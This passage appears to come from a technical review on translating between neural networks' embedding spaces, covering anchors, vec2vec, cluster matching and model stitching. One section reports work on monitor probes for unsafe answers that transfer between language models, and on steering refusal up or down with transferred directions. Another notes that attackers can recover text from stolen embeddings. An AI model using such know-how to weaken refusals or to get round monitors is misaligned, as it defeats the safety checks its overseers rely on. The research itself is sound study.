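Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so if two clusters lie in the same direction from the origin at different distances, their relative representations coincide and no classifier can separate them. Straight-line distances would distinguish them. Since it is rarely clear in advance how two networks' spaces differ, a later method by Cannistraci and colleagues, which Maiorca includes in his thesis, combines several relative representations, each built with a different similarity function.

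### How many anchors, and which ones

With fewer anchors than coordinates, inputs that differ only in directions the anchors don't span can become indistinguishable. Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors when the encoder was frozen, but extra anchors sometimes made training unstable when they trained the encoder at the same time. In their test on photographs in 20 classes, classifiers trained on RexNet, the only encoder with more coordinates than anchors, had the largest losses, but this pattern didn't hold on ImageNet. A simple task needs far fewer anchors because it depends on only a few directions.

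The method of choosing anchors matters less than their coverage. For word vectors, Moschella and colleagues compared random words, words spread as far apart as possible, words near the centres of clusters, and frequent words, and found similar results. Spreading the anchors out preserved neighbours best, but random sampling worked well enough that they made it their default. Anchors that are all alike give nearly identical coordinates, and for classification the anchors should include examples of every class.

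Sometimes only a few matched pairs are available, as with two languages and a short dictionary. It is possible to grow such a list:

1. Describe all the unmatched inputs in both spaces by their similarity to the known anchors.
2. Match inputs that are each other's nearest neighbours in this description.
3. Add the most confident matches to the anchors and repeat.

An early mistake can lead to more, so holding out a few known pairs is a useful check. Maiorca's thesis includes a 2023 method by Cannistraci and colleagues for this problem.

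Errors in the list of matched anchors can do little harm. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) hid which anchor in one language model corresponded to which in another, then tried to match them using only the distances among the anchors. They correctly matched only 20.7% (chance was 0.16%), yet classifiers that used the resulting matches kept more than 90% of their original score. Most of the wrong matches were probably between similar texts. If so, the classifiers relied on the broad arrangement of topics, and their success is little evidence of whether anchors could identify individual inputs.

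### Getting back to ordinary coordinates

The biggest practical drawback is that the receiving component must have been trained on similarities. An existing classifier, or the later layers of a language model, takes ordinary vectors as input. Training a new component on relative representations lowers accuracy only slightly (from 68.9 to 66.7 on CIFAR-100), but that doesn't help when the existing component must stay unchanged.

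Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, remove this requirement by reversing the description on the receiving side. Let the rows of A_X be the sender's anchor vectors, centred and scaled to length 1, and let A_Y hold the receiver's. The procedure has three steps:

1. Centre the sender's vector, scale it to length 1 to get x, and compute the cosines r = A_X x.
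2. Find the vector in the receiver's space that has these dot products with the receiver's anchors: y = A_Y⁺ r, where A_Y⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution.
3. Restore the receiver's usual length and add back its average.

Neither the sender nor the receiver needs the other's vectors. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so the original length is lost. This is a minor problem for most classifiers, because lengthening the input vector mainly raises their confidence without changing their top prediction.

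The second step is numerically unstable when anchors are similar, because small errors in the cosines cause large errors in y. Maiorca and colleagues therefore keep only anchors that point in sufficiently different directions. They repeat this selection several times from different random starts and average the resulting vectors. On TREC, a few well-separated anchors worked better than many similar ones. The table gives the accuracy of existing classifiers, averaged over pairs of encoders.

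| Task | Own encoder | Other encoder, no translation | Inverse relative projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| N24News (news items) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

On TREC, the rotation (0.79) and affine map (0.82) of 2023 did better. A possible reason is that the anchor procedure handles stretching badly. It amounts to multiplying by a single matrix, A_Y⁺A_X. If the two spaces differ by a rotation, and the anchors span the sender's space, this matrix is exactly that rotation. But if the anchors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, and the receiver's space doubles the second axis, the anchors become (1, 2) and (1, −2). The correct translation of (0.6, 0.8) is then (0.6, 1.6), but the procedure returns a multiple of (0.6, 0.4). It halves the second coordinate instead of doubling it, because when the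 anchors' second coordinates double, the translated vector's must halve to give the same dot products. A least-squares map fitted on the same two pairs would be exact. So if both sets of anchor vectors are available in one place, a directly fitted map is usually the better choice.

In the same study, a high cosine between translated and correct sentence vectors is weak evidence of accurate translation. Maiorca and colleagues translated sentence vectors from Spanish, French and Japanese encoders into an English encoder's space, and the translations had an average cosine of 0.97 with the correct vectors. But two different English sentences had an average cosine of 0.93, so returning the average English vector for every input would score about √0.93, or 0.96.

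### Probes that work on several language models

Most work on anchors in 2026 concerns probes, which are classifiers that developers use to detect unsafe or incorrect answers. Developers normally have to collect labels and train new probes for every model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model's distances to 300 or 600 anchors and applied them unchanged to other models. They measured distance by the angle between vectors instead of its cosine, which carries the same information. To avoid choosing a layer, they joined the hidden states from all layers into one vector before measuring the angle, so layers whose hidden states have larger magnitudes count for more.

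The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For a yes-or-no property, this is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that transferred best among the other models, without using labels from the target.

| What the probe predicts | Own hidden states | Own anchor distances | Probe from another model |
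| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct option in trivia questions | 93.4 | 93.7 | 89.6 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

Ordinary probes performed at chance when exchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and depth, so the anchors were essential for the exchange. Anchors also helped within a single model when the data changed. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on an easier set scored 75.3 with anchors and 63.0 without. When the model changed too, the probe with anchors scored 70.5.

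Some transfers also clearly failed. Transferred probes for mathematical correctness scored 52 to 53 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own hidden states reached 78.5. On one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, every probe from another model was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although that model's own probe did well. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, transfer from a Llama model with one billion parameters to one with 70 billion reached 94.8, but transfer in the opposite direction was near chance.

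Bakker and Louizos conclude that language models organise information about their own behaviour in compatible ways, but the results may have a simpler explanation. In the trivia tests, the probe uses the hidden state just before the model answers, so it may only be detecting which option the model is about to choose. That option is usually correct only if the model is accurate, which fits their finding that transfer was worse to models that answered poorly. In mathematics, a probe could be detecting how hard the problem is, and hard problems are hard for most models. Comparing the results with those of a probe given only the question text would help to settle this. For someone who only wants a working monitor, the explanation matters less than the failures, which are hard to predict without labels from the new model.

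### Transferring directions as well as probes

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used 300 anchor prompts to transfer steering vectors. They studied five model families and ten properties, such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment. In each source model, the direction for a property is the average hidden state for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. Kim and Han described each direction by its cosines with the centred anchors and averaged these descriptions over the source models.

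To use the average description c in a new model, they computed Aᵀc, where A contains that model's centred and normalised anchors. This avoids the unstable inversion, but it is not an exact inverse. If the description came from a direction v in the same model, the result would be AᵀAv, which exaggerates the directions along which the anchors vary most.

Descriptions of the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between these models and Gemma. A probe identified which of the ten properties a prompt belonged to with 83% accuracy when the new model was one of the first four, but with only 16% accuracy when it was Gemma, where guessing would give 10%. In Mistral, moving from a strong push against refusal to an equally strong push towards it raised the refusal rate by 22 to 46 percentage points, depending on the test set, while random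 directions had almost no effect. Detection worked well with as few as 75 anchors, or with only two source models.

The steering result is the most convincing, because the transferred direction had to work inside the receiving model. The detection result is weaker than it seems. The ten kinds of prompt mostly came from different datasets, so a probe could detect the dataset instead of the property. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families, which requires labelled examples from every model, including the one treated as new. They report that agreement is stable over a broad range of middle layers, so this choice may have little effect. They don't explain why Gemma differs. A few very large coordinates could be responsible, because their method centres the hidden states but doesn't rescale the coordinates. Standardising the coordinates would be an easy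 way to test this.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, avoids hidden coordinates altogether by measuring distances between a model's outputs. Each text gives a probability distribution over the next token. The Fisher–Rao distance between two such distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

which is twice the angle between the vectors of their square-rooted probabilities. Stretching a hidden layer doesn't affect these distances if the next layer compensates. Each model can use its own vocabulary, because the comparison between models involves only the distances.

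Across ten models, the rankings of text pairs from nearest to farthest had an average correlation of 0.88 when distances were measured on outputs and 0.62 when they were measured on hidden states from the middle layers. A linear probe trained on one model to identify eight categories of meaning was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 72% on the same model and 12.5% for guessing. Transfer accuracy rose to 70% when Picozzi used only the geometry the models shared, and fell below chance with only the geometry particular to each model. The drawback of comparing outputs is that two texts with the same likely continuations look alike, however much their hidden states differ.

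## Translating with no matched examples

Fitted maps and anchors both need inputs that both networks have encoded. Sometimes there are none, for example when a database of vectors survives but the encoder and the original texts are lost. Translation can still work if the two networks' vectors form clouds of points with the same irregular shape, because one cloud then fits over the other in only one way.

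### How a shape fixes the correspondence

Suppose one encoder places "cat" and "dog" 3 apart, "dog" and "horse" 4 apart, and "cat" and "horse" 5 apart. A second encoder produces three unlabelled vectors, P, Q and R, for the same words. P and Q are 5 apart, Q and R are 3 apart, and P and R are 4 apart. Cat is 3 and 5 from the other words, and only Q has those distances, so Q is cat. By the same reasoning, R is dog and P is horse. If all the distances were equal, all six possible matchings would fit equally well.

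Usually the two encoders have processed different texts, so the vectors have no exact partners. Only the overall distributions can be matched, using features such as where the clumps lie and how large they are. This makes symmetry a bigger problem. If the vectors followed a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, no amount of unpaired data could determine the rotation. If every direction had a different variance, one could match directions in order of variance, but each could still point either way, leaving 2⁷⁶⁸ equally good maps for vectors with 768 coordinates. For the data to determine a single map, the distribution has to be lopsided, for example with clusters of different sizes at uneven distances. It also helps to allow only rotations and reflections, because an arbitrary affine map can produce any variances, which makes them useless for matching directions.

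The two collections of texts must also be similar. Suppose one has 50 sports reports and 50 legal texts, and the other has 90 sports reports and 10 legal texts. Any one-to-one matching has to pair at least 40 legal texts with sports reports, however good the encoders are.

### Word translation

This approach began with word vectors. As Dar recounts, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever found in 2013 that word vectors are arranged similarly in different languages, and they used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between languages. In 2017 Conneau and colleagues learned the map without a dictionary by training it against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell mapped vectors from genuine ones in the target language. Once the discriminator can only guess, the mapped vectors overlap with the genuine ones.

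Others searched for the matches explicitly. Hoshen and Wolf alternated between matching words and refitting the map, and restarted the procedure 500 times to avoid bad solutions. Several groups used optimal transport, a method for moving one cloud of points onto another so that the points travel as little as possible in total.

In 2018, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić found that the adversarial method did much worse on some languages with rich systems of word endings. It also did much worse when the two languages' texts came from different domains, or when different algorithms had produced their vectors. Using words spelled identically in both languages as a rough dictionary made the method more reliable.

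Dar explains that texts are harder to match than words because the number of possible sentences is unlimited, and two collections of sentences may have none in common. Words are easier because a language has a limited vocabulary, most words have a counterpart in another language, and a word's frequency helps to identify it.

### How vec2vec works

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which they describe as the first method to translate text embeddings without any pairs. A vector x from encoder 1 reaches encoder 2's space in three steps:

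1. An input adapter A₁, specific to encoder 1, maps x into a shared latent space.
2. A network T, the same for both encoders, processes the result.
3. An output adapter B₂, specific to encoder 2, maps it into encoder 2's space.

The translator is therefore F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))). In the other direction it is F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))). All the modules are small neural networks, and training adjusts them together to reduce four losses:

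- **Adversarial loss.** Two discriminators try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, one in each encoder's space. Two more do the same job in the shared latent space. The loss is low when they fail.
- **Reconstruction loss.** Sending x through A₁, T and encoder 1's own output adapter B₁ should return x. The loss is the squared distance from x.
- **Cycle-consistency loss.** Translating x to the other space and back should also return x, so the loss is ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
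- **Distance-preservation loss.** For each pair of inputs in a batch, the loss is the squared difference between their dot product before translation and their dot product after it.

An example shows why one loss isn't enough. Suppose a translator sends sports reports to the legal cluster and legal texts to the sports cluster. If the clusters have the same size and shape, no discriminator can detect the error. Cycle consistency doesn't reveal it either, since swapping the clusters twice puts every vector back. Distance preservation reveals the error if sports and law lie at different distances from the other topics. But if the cloud is symmetric, a translator that mirrors it satisfies all four losses.

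Jha and colleagues tested the method by removing parts of it. When translating from the GTE encoder to the GTR encoder, the full method had a top-1 retrieval accuracy of 0.91 among 8,192 candidates. Accuracy fell to 0.00 without distance preservation, cycle consistency or the latent discriminators. It also fell to 0.00 when they did not tune the training settings, which suggests that the method is fragile.

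Each model learned from two sets of a million passages with no text in common. The passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. Training took one to seven days on a graphics card. Because adversarial training is unstable, Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the best result. This selection is a weakness for a method meant for people without matched pairs, because measuring retrieval accuracy requires pairs and a low training loss doesn't guarantee a correct translation.

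The method also needs a lot of data. With a million GTR vectors, top-1 retrieval accuracy was 0.81 using 50,000 GTE vectors but 0.01 using 10,000.

### What the untranslated vectors already achieve

The main experiment covered five encoders that produce vectors with 768 coordinates. E5, GTE and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on Google's T5, and Granite on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT trained separately. Translating from each encoder to each of the others gives 20 directions. Average cosine similarity to the correct vector reached 0.92, and top-1 retrieval accuracy on Natural Questions was above 0.9 in 18 directions.

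Jha and colleagues also measured retrieval with no translation, comparing one encoder's raw vectors with another's. The table shows their average results for the six directions among the BERT-based encoders and for the 14 other directions.

| Test texts | Candidates | BERT-based, untranslated | BERT-based, vec2vec | Others, untranslated | Others, vec2vec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
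| Tweets | 800 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The BERT-based encoders didn't need a translator, probably because they were all built from the same model. The highest cosine, 0.92, came from one such pair, Stella to GTE, where the raw vectors already gave perfect retrieval. On medical records, vec2vec made retrieval worse in four of the six directions. For GTE to E5, for example, retrieval fell from 0.98 to 0.54.

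The other 14 directions are the main achievement, because shared coordinates can't explain why retrieval on Natural Questions rose from zero to between 0.82 and 1.00. But the three BERT-based encoders have almost interchangeable vectors, so there are effectively only three separate spaces to connect, and the 14 results aren't independent.

On medical records, top-1 retrieval in these directions ranged from 0.60 for Granite to GTR down to 0.01 between GTR and E5. The records were distinct enough to tell apart, since untranslated BERT-based vectors matched at 0.59 or better. The translators had not learned a map that worked for medical text. They still preserved some coarse information, since from GTR to E5 the correct record ranked about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for guessing.

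Cosine similarity does not reveal this failure. The GTR-to-E5 translations of medical records had an average cosine of 0.82 with the correct vectors, almost the same as the 0.83 on Natural Questions, where top-1 retrieval was 0.84. Similarly, the output of one optimal transport algorithm from Granite to GTE had a cosine of 0.85 with the correct vectors but retrieved none of them, while vec2vec had a cosine of 0.87 and retrieved 95%. The likely cause is again a large component that all the vectors share.

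### The claim of a universal geometry

Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis for networks trained with the same objective and the same kind of input. They claim that such networks converge on a universal latent space even if their data and architectures differ, and that translations between them can be learned without any matched examples.

The vec2vec experiments suggest that unpaired translation is possible between some encoders, but they don't justify the word "universal". Each model connected only two encoders and had its own latent space. Any two spaces with a good translator between them have a shared space in this sense, because either one can serve as the shared space. The encoders were also small, with at most 278 million parameters, and both sets of training passages came from the same source.

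The results also don't show that the shared structure consists of meaning. A sentence's vector probably reflects its wording too, such as how often it uses common words, and two encoders trained on English could both capture that. Matching encoders trained on different languages would be a harder test.

The drop in performance on medical records could be evidence against a universal geometry, or it could come from the translator. A flexible network trained on Wikipedia passages can learn a map that is accurate for those passages but inaccurate for other text, even if a single rotation would work for both Wikipedia and medical records. Fitting a rotation on paired embeddings of Wikipedia passages and testing it on medical records would show which explanation is right.

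Results with CLIP suggest that training can fail even when the geometry doesn't prevent translation. OpenAI trained CLIP on images with captions, but here it encoded only text. Top-1 retrieval between GTE and CLIP was 0.00 in both directions, while between Stella and CLIP it was 0.31 in one direction and 0.61 in the other. Stella's vectors match GTE's perfectly, so translating from GTE to CLIP through Stella should work much better than translating directly did.

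### Matching clusters instead of training against a discriminator

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training with clustering and a linear map. It assumes that two large samples of similar texts contain roughly the same topics, so the clusters should correspond even though the individual texts don't. After centring the vectors and scaling them to length 1, it works as follows:

1. Group each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters.
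2. Compute the cosines S^A between all the cluster centres in one space and S^B between those in the other. Find the pairing π that makes the two tables agree best, by maximising Σᵢⱼ S^A(i, j) · S^B(π(i), π(j)).
3. Repeat this 30 times on new clusterings. The 600 matched centres then serve as anchors, and each vector gets a list of its similarities to them.
4. Pair each source vector with the average of the 50 target vectors that have the most similar lists, and fit a rotation to these artificial pairs.
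5. Translate 10,000 source vectors with the current map, pair each with the average of its 50 nearest target vectors, fit a new rotation and move the map halfway towards it. Repeat this 50 to 100 times.
6. Make one last correction by clustering again, this time with 500 clusters and with the translated source centres as the starting points in the target space.

The second step is the three-word puzzle again, with cluster centres in place of words. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair 20 centres, so the program starts from a random pairing, swaps pairs as long as this improves the score, and keeps the best of 30 attempts. It still makes mistakes, but repeating the clustering reduces their effect, because correct matches recur across runs and errors mostly don't.

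Dar tested the method on the same 20 directions with about 26,000 vectors on each side. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Top-1 retrieval was between 0.96 and 1.00, and three runs gave almost identical results. From E5 to GTR, vec2vec's worst direction, top-1 retrieval was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for vec2vec. Only GTR and GTE were a problem. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution for this pair, so Dar used 30. It still failed occasionally, but even then top-1 retrieval was about 0.9. Someone without test pairs wouldn't have known that the number of clusters needed changing.

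The average cosines were 0.49 to 0.71, lower than vec2vec's even though retrieval was better. Dar attributes the low cosines partly to centring, which removes a common component that makes up 30–70% of a vector's length.

These results are better evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's, because a rotation can't bend one space to fit the other as a nonlinear network can. Dar's final map is an average of rotations, so it may not be exactly a rotation itself and could change the shape slightly, but the encoders' spaces must already have had nearly the same shape. The results also show that translating between these encoders doesn't require the special latent space. Dar didn't report tests on tweets or medical records, so it is unclear whether the simpler map works better than vec2vec on unfamiliar texts.

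### A replication, and a return to optimal transport

In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues reran both methods on ten pairs made from the same five encoders. They scored each translation by the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the right one does. This score is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for guessing. mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003 and vec2vec 0.41.

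The poor score for vec2vec doesn't directly contradict the original results, because Schnaus and colleagues trained on 250,000 passages per side instead of a million and averaged over runs instead of keeping the best. The average would be 0.41 if 18% of runs succeeded completely and the rest stayed at chance. Still, the score suggests that someone who trains vec2vec once, with no pairs to check the result, will probably get a useless translator.

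Their own method, GeoWarP, refines Dar's and almost never put a wrong passage ahead of the right one. It is a form of Wasserstein Procrustes, an approach from word translation that looks for a rotation W and a matching T at the same time by minimising

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖W xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight with which xᵢ is matched to yⱼ. Either half of the problem is easy if the other is known. Given the matching, the Procrustes formula gives the best rotation. Given the rotation, a standard assignment algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching. GeoWarP alternates between the two on random batches of 10,000 vectors.

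The hard part is choosing a starting point. Matching every vector equally with every other gives no information about the rotation, because the fit then depends only on the two average vectors, which centring has made zero. A random start usually leads to a bad solution. GeoWarP therefore starts from matched clusters, as Dar's method does, but uses a stronger solver to pair the centres, choosing the pairing with the highest CKA. Schnaus and colleagues found that the quality of this pairing mattered more than any other design choice. Repeating the clustering also helped a lot. On Natural Questions, the average score before refinement improved from 0.10 with one clustering to 0.0003 with 30.

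The Gromov–Wasserstein problem is to pair points so that the similarities within each space agree. Jha and colleagues tried this approach as one of four optimal-transport algorithms for comparison. All four retrieved essentially nothing between unrelated encoders, although both sets of vectors came from the same texts, which should have made matching easier. The other three compared vectors across the two spaces directly, which is meaningless if the spaces differ by a rotation. Gromov–Wasserstein compares similarities within each space instead, so it more likely failed because it got stuck in a bad solution among thousands of points. Matching a few dozen cluster centres is much easier.

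### Matching images with text

Schnaus and colleagues ran their main experiment on images and captions, so the two networks took different kinds of input. They combined seven vision models with three language models and fitted each rotation on images from one half of MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and captions from the other half. They then tested the rotations on 40,504 other photographs with their captions.

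| Method | Average score (0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
| --- | --- |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.223 |
| GeoWarP | 0.154 |
| GeoWarP, captions from another dataset | 0.236 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs | 0.0006 |

vec2vec was close to chance for most pairs of models. GeoWarP was clearly better than chance, but a score of 0.154 means that about 6,200 wrong captions were closer to the average photograph than the right one. For CLIP the number is about 24. Blind matching found the right kind of scene, not the right caption.

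Coarse matching is enough for some tasks. Schnaus and colleagues translated image vectors into the language model's space and gave each image the nearest class name. On average, the name was correct for 47% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, against 10% for guessing. With one combination of models it was correct for 69%, compared with 37% for an earlier method by Schnaus and others that matched the average vectors of whole classes. They also translated captions into image vectors and passed these vectors to an image generator that had not been trained on captions. The pictures often showed the right type of object and scene but missed the details.

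Another dataset had longer captions. The difference between 0.154 and 0.236 was mostly due to one of the language models, Qwen3-8B. To get a vector from it, Schnaus and colleagues prompted it to imagine the scene and averaged its hidden states over the text it generated. This worked well for short captions but badly for long ones. The short-caption result is one of the few signs that blind matching can work with a text-generating model's hidden states, not only with sentence encoders. The captions in both datasets describe photographs, though, and Schnaus and colleagues warn that much text on the web doesn't describe anything visible.

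In their tests in other fields, the method was slightly better than specialised ones at matching two kinds of measurement on the same cells and at matching the brain scans of different people. It did no better than chance at matching tissue slides with CT or MRI scans, or magnetic recordings of brain activity with words, though each of these tests had fewer than 200 examples.

Among the image–text pairs, CKA explained 73% of the variation in how well blind matching worked, and the overlap of nearest neighbours explained 40%. Agreement on the overall arrangement seems to matter more here than agreement on neighbours, even though the evidence that models converge is stronger for neighbours. This may be partly because GeoWarP itself maximises CKA between cluster centres. The convergence hypothesis predicts better matching with larger models. Schnaus and colleagues saw no strong trend of this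 kind, but they tested too few models to rule one out.

### Checking the result, and adding a few pairs

Computing CKA requires matched pairs, so it can't predict success when there are none. Schnaus and colleagues say there is currently no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to match. One partial check is to run the method several times on different samples and compare the rotations. If they disagree, the data don't determine the answer, but even rotations that agree could be wrong, for instance because the two collections cover different topics.

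Few people who work with text encoders lack matched examples, since pairs are usually easy to make. The main exception is an attacker with stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues showed that translating stored embeddings without matched examples can reveal content from the original text. For some pairs of encoders, they recovered at least some information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

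For images and text, or for scientific measurements, pairs can be expensive to collect, but even a few help a lot. GeoWarP can use known pairs both to match clusters and to fit the rotation, where it gives them as much total weight as all the unpaired vectors in a batch. In a test with one vision model and Qwen3-8B, methods that relied on pairs needed between 100 and 500 of them to equal GeoWarP with none, and one never did. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's score, where lower is better, was at most one-fourteenth of the best alternative's. With 1,000, an ordinary fitted rotation was almost as good as GeoWarP. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but starts from the pairs, fitting a linear map on a few of them and then refining it on unpaired images and text with optimal transport.

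A few pairs are also the best test of a blind translation. With ten held-out pairs and 8,192 candidates, random guessing has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least one right.

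## Stitching networks together to test a translation

Stitching directly tests whether the receiving network can compute with a translated vector, which cosine similarity and retrieval don't show. It involves running the rest of the receiving network on the vector and checking the network's answers.

### The stitching penalty

Take two trained networks, A and B, and leave both frozen. Keep the first i layers of A, written A≤i, and everything in B after layer j, written B>j. Join them with a simple map T:

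h(x) = B>j(T(A≤i(x)))

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the error of the best stitched network minus the error of B alone. If B misclassifies 5% of images and the best stitched network misclassifies 7%, the penalty is two percentage points. A negative penalty means that B's late layers make fewer errors with A's vectors than with B's own.

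T has to be simple, because a powerful map could learn the task by itself. It usually applies the same affine map to every token, or to every position in an image. Bansal and colleagues also tried retraining all of B's late layers instead of only T, and this could fail to distinguish a trained A from an untrained one.

The penalty measures how well B can use A's translated vectors, rather than how similar the two networks' vectors are. Suppose A's vectors contain all the information B needs, plus 1,000 coordinates of random noise. The noise lowers CKA, but T can discard it, so the penalty need not rise. The penalty also depends on the direction of translation, since A's vectors may work well enough in B even if B's don't in A.

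### Fitting the map to vectors or to the task

There are two main ways to fit T. Direct matching minimises the distance between T's output and the vector that B computes for the same input, which is the least-squares fit described earlier. Task training runs the whole stitched network, compares its answers with the correct labels and adjusts T to reduce the errors, without using B's vectors as targets.

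Suppose B's late layers use only the first coordinate, where a positive number means "animal", and B's own vector for a cat is (2, 7). Under direct matching, (2, 0) has an error of 7 and (−1, 7) has an error of 3, so the second vector scores better, although only the first gives the right answer. Under task training, (2, 0) is acceptable, but so is (500, −40), which is unlike anything B produces.

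Other objectives lie between these two. One trains T to reproduce B's output probabilities instead of the labels. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes another, which matches B's activations at the stitch and at every later layer up to the second-to-last. It divides each layer's error by the size of B's activations there and averages over the layers, so differences that B's later layers discard count for less.

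Direct matching has an advantage for translation because any component that takes B's vectors as input might be able to use the translated vectors, whereas a map trained on a task has only been shown to work for that task.

### The early results

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether two image networks capture the same visual information. According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier.

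Two studies in 2021 turned stitching into a general tool for comparing networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined convolutional networks that had the same design but different random starting weights, and found that a single affine layer matched them surprisingly well. They also found that the initial value of T affects the result of training, so later studies often start from the direct-matching solution.

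Bansal and colleagues used task training on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points between networks with different starting weights, and at most 5 between a network trained on labels and one that had learned its features without them. Early layers that were wider, or had been trained on more data or for longer, could even improve a weaker network. The penalty was high when A was untrained, especially in late layers, so T was not simply learning the task. CKA was inconsistent on the same comparisons and sometimes close to zero.

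They took these results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. High alignment therefore limits the error, though a stitch may still work well when alignment is low.

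Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) found the first sign of a problem with stitching as a test in *Model Stitching*. They got high accuracy from small ResNets even when they fed the output of late layers in one network into much earlier layers of another, although those layers should have different functions.

### Stitches between networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that they knew relied on different information. The receiver had learned to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it depended on shape. One sender had learned only the background colours. They trained the stitch on images where every digit had its own background colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

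The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, so it was then shown only plain coloured squares, with no digits. The receiver had been trained on greyscale digits. The stitched network matched each colour to its digit with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on real digits.

Instead of using a sender, they chose ten random vectors, one per class, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and stitched these into the receiver with full success. In another test, they stitched a network to itself and trained T on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers.

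The next table shows their results with larger networks. The middle columns give accuracy in percent with the stitch before the third block of layers, the fifth block or the final classifier. Stylized is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer helps to classify images, so a network has to learn shapes.

| Sender → receiver | Third block | Fifth block | Classifier | Receiver alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
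| ImageNet → Stylized | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes → birdsong | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the sender's vectors form tight clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. When they spread the random clusters out, accuracy fell. The explanation is convincing because ten classes give only ten cluster centres, while the layers of a ResNet-18 have at least 64 channels. An affine map with that many coordinates can generally fit ten pairs exactly, so T can move each cluster to the position of any class in B's space. An untrained network fails because it doesn't sort images by class, so that control can't rule out a sender that sorts them by the wrong cue.

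The noise experiment is less damaging than it looks. Each random vector stood for one class and so contained the answer, and the stitch correctly showed that B's late layers could read it out. But the objection is still decisive against the "Anna Karenina" reading, and it matters for translation too. A stitch that depends on colour will fail when the digits appear on other backgrounds, and a test set with the same colours won't reveal this.

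Comparing accuracies doesn't show which network has the better representation. At some layers, stitching the shape network into the colour network gave higher accuracy than the colour network had alone, and the reverse was also true. Stitching a network to itself also raised its accuracy, so even a simple translation T does some extra learning.

### Stricter tests

A similarity measure should at least rate a layer as most similar to itself. In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2025) checked this with ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They also checked whether each measure matched a layer to the corresponding layer of another copy. The table gives the percentage of layers identified correctly.

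| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Another ResNet | Another transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Stitch, direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Stitch, task training | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

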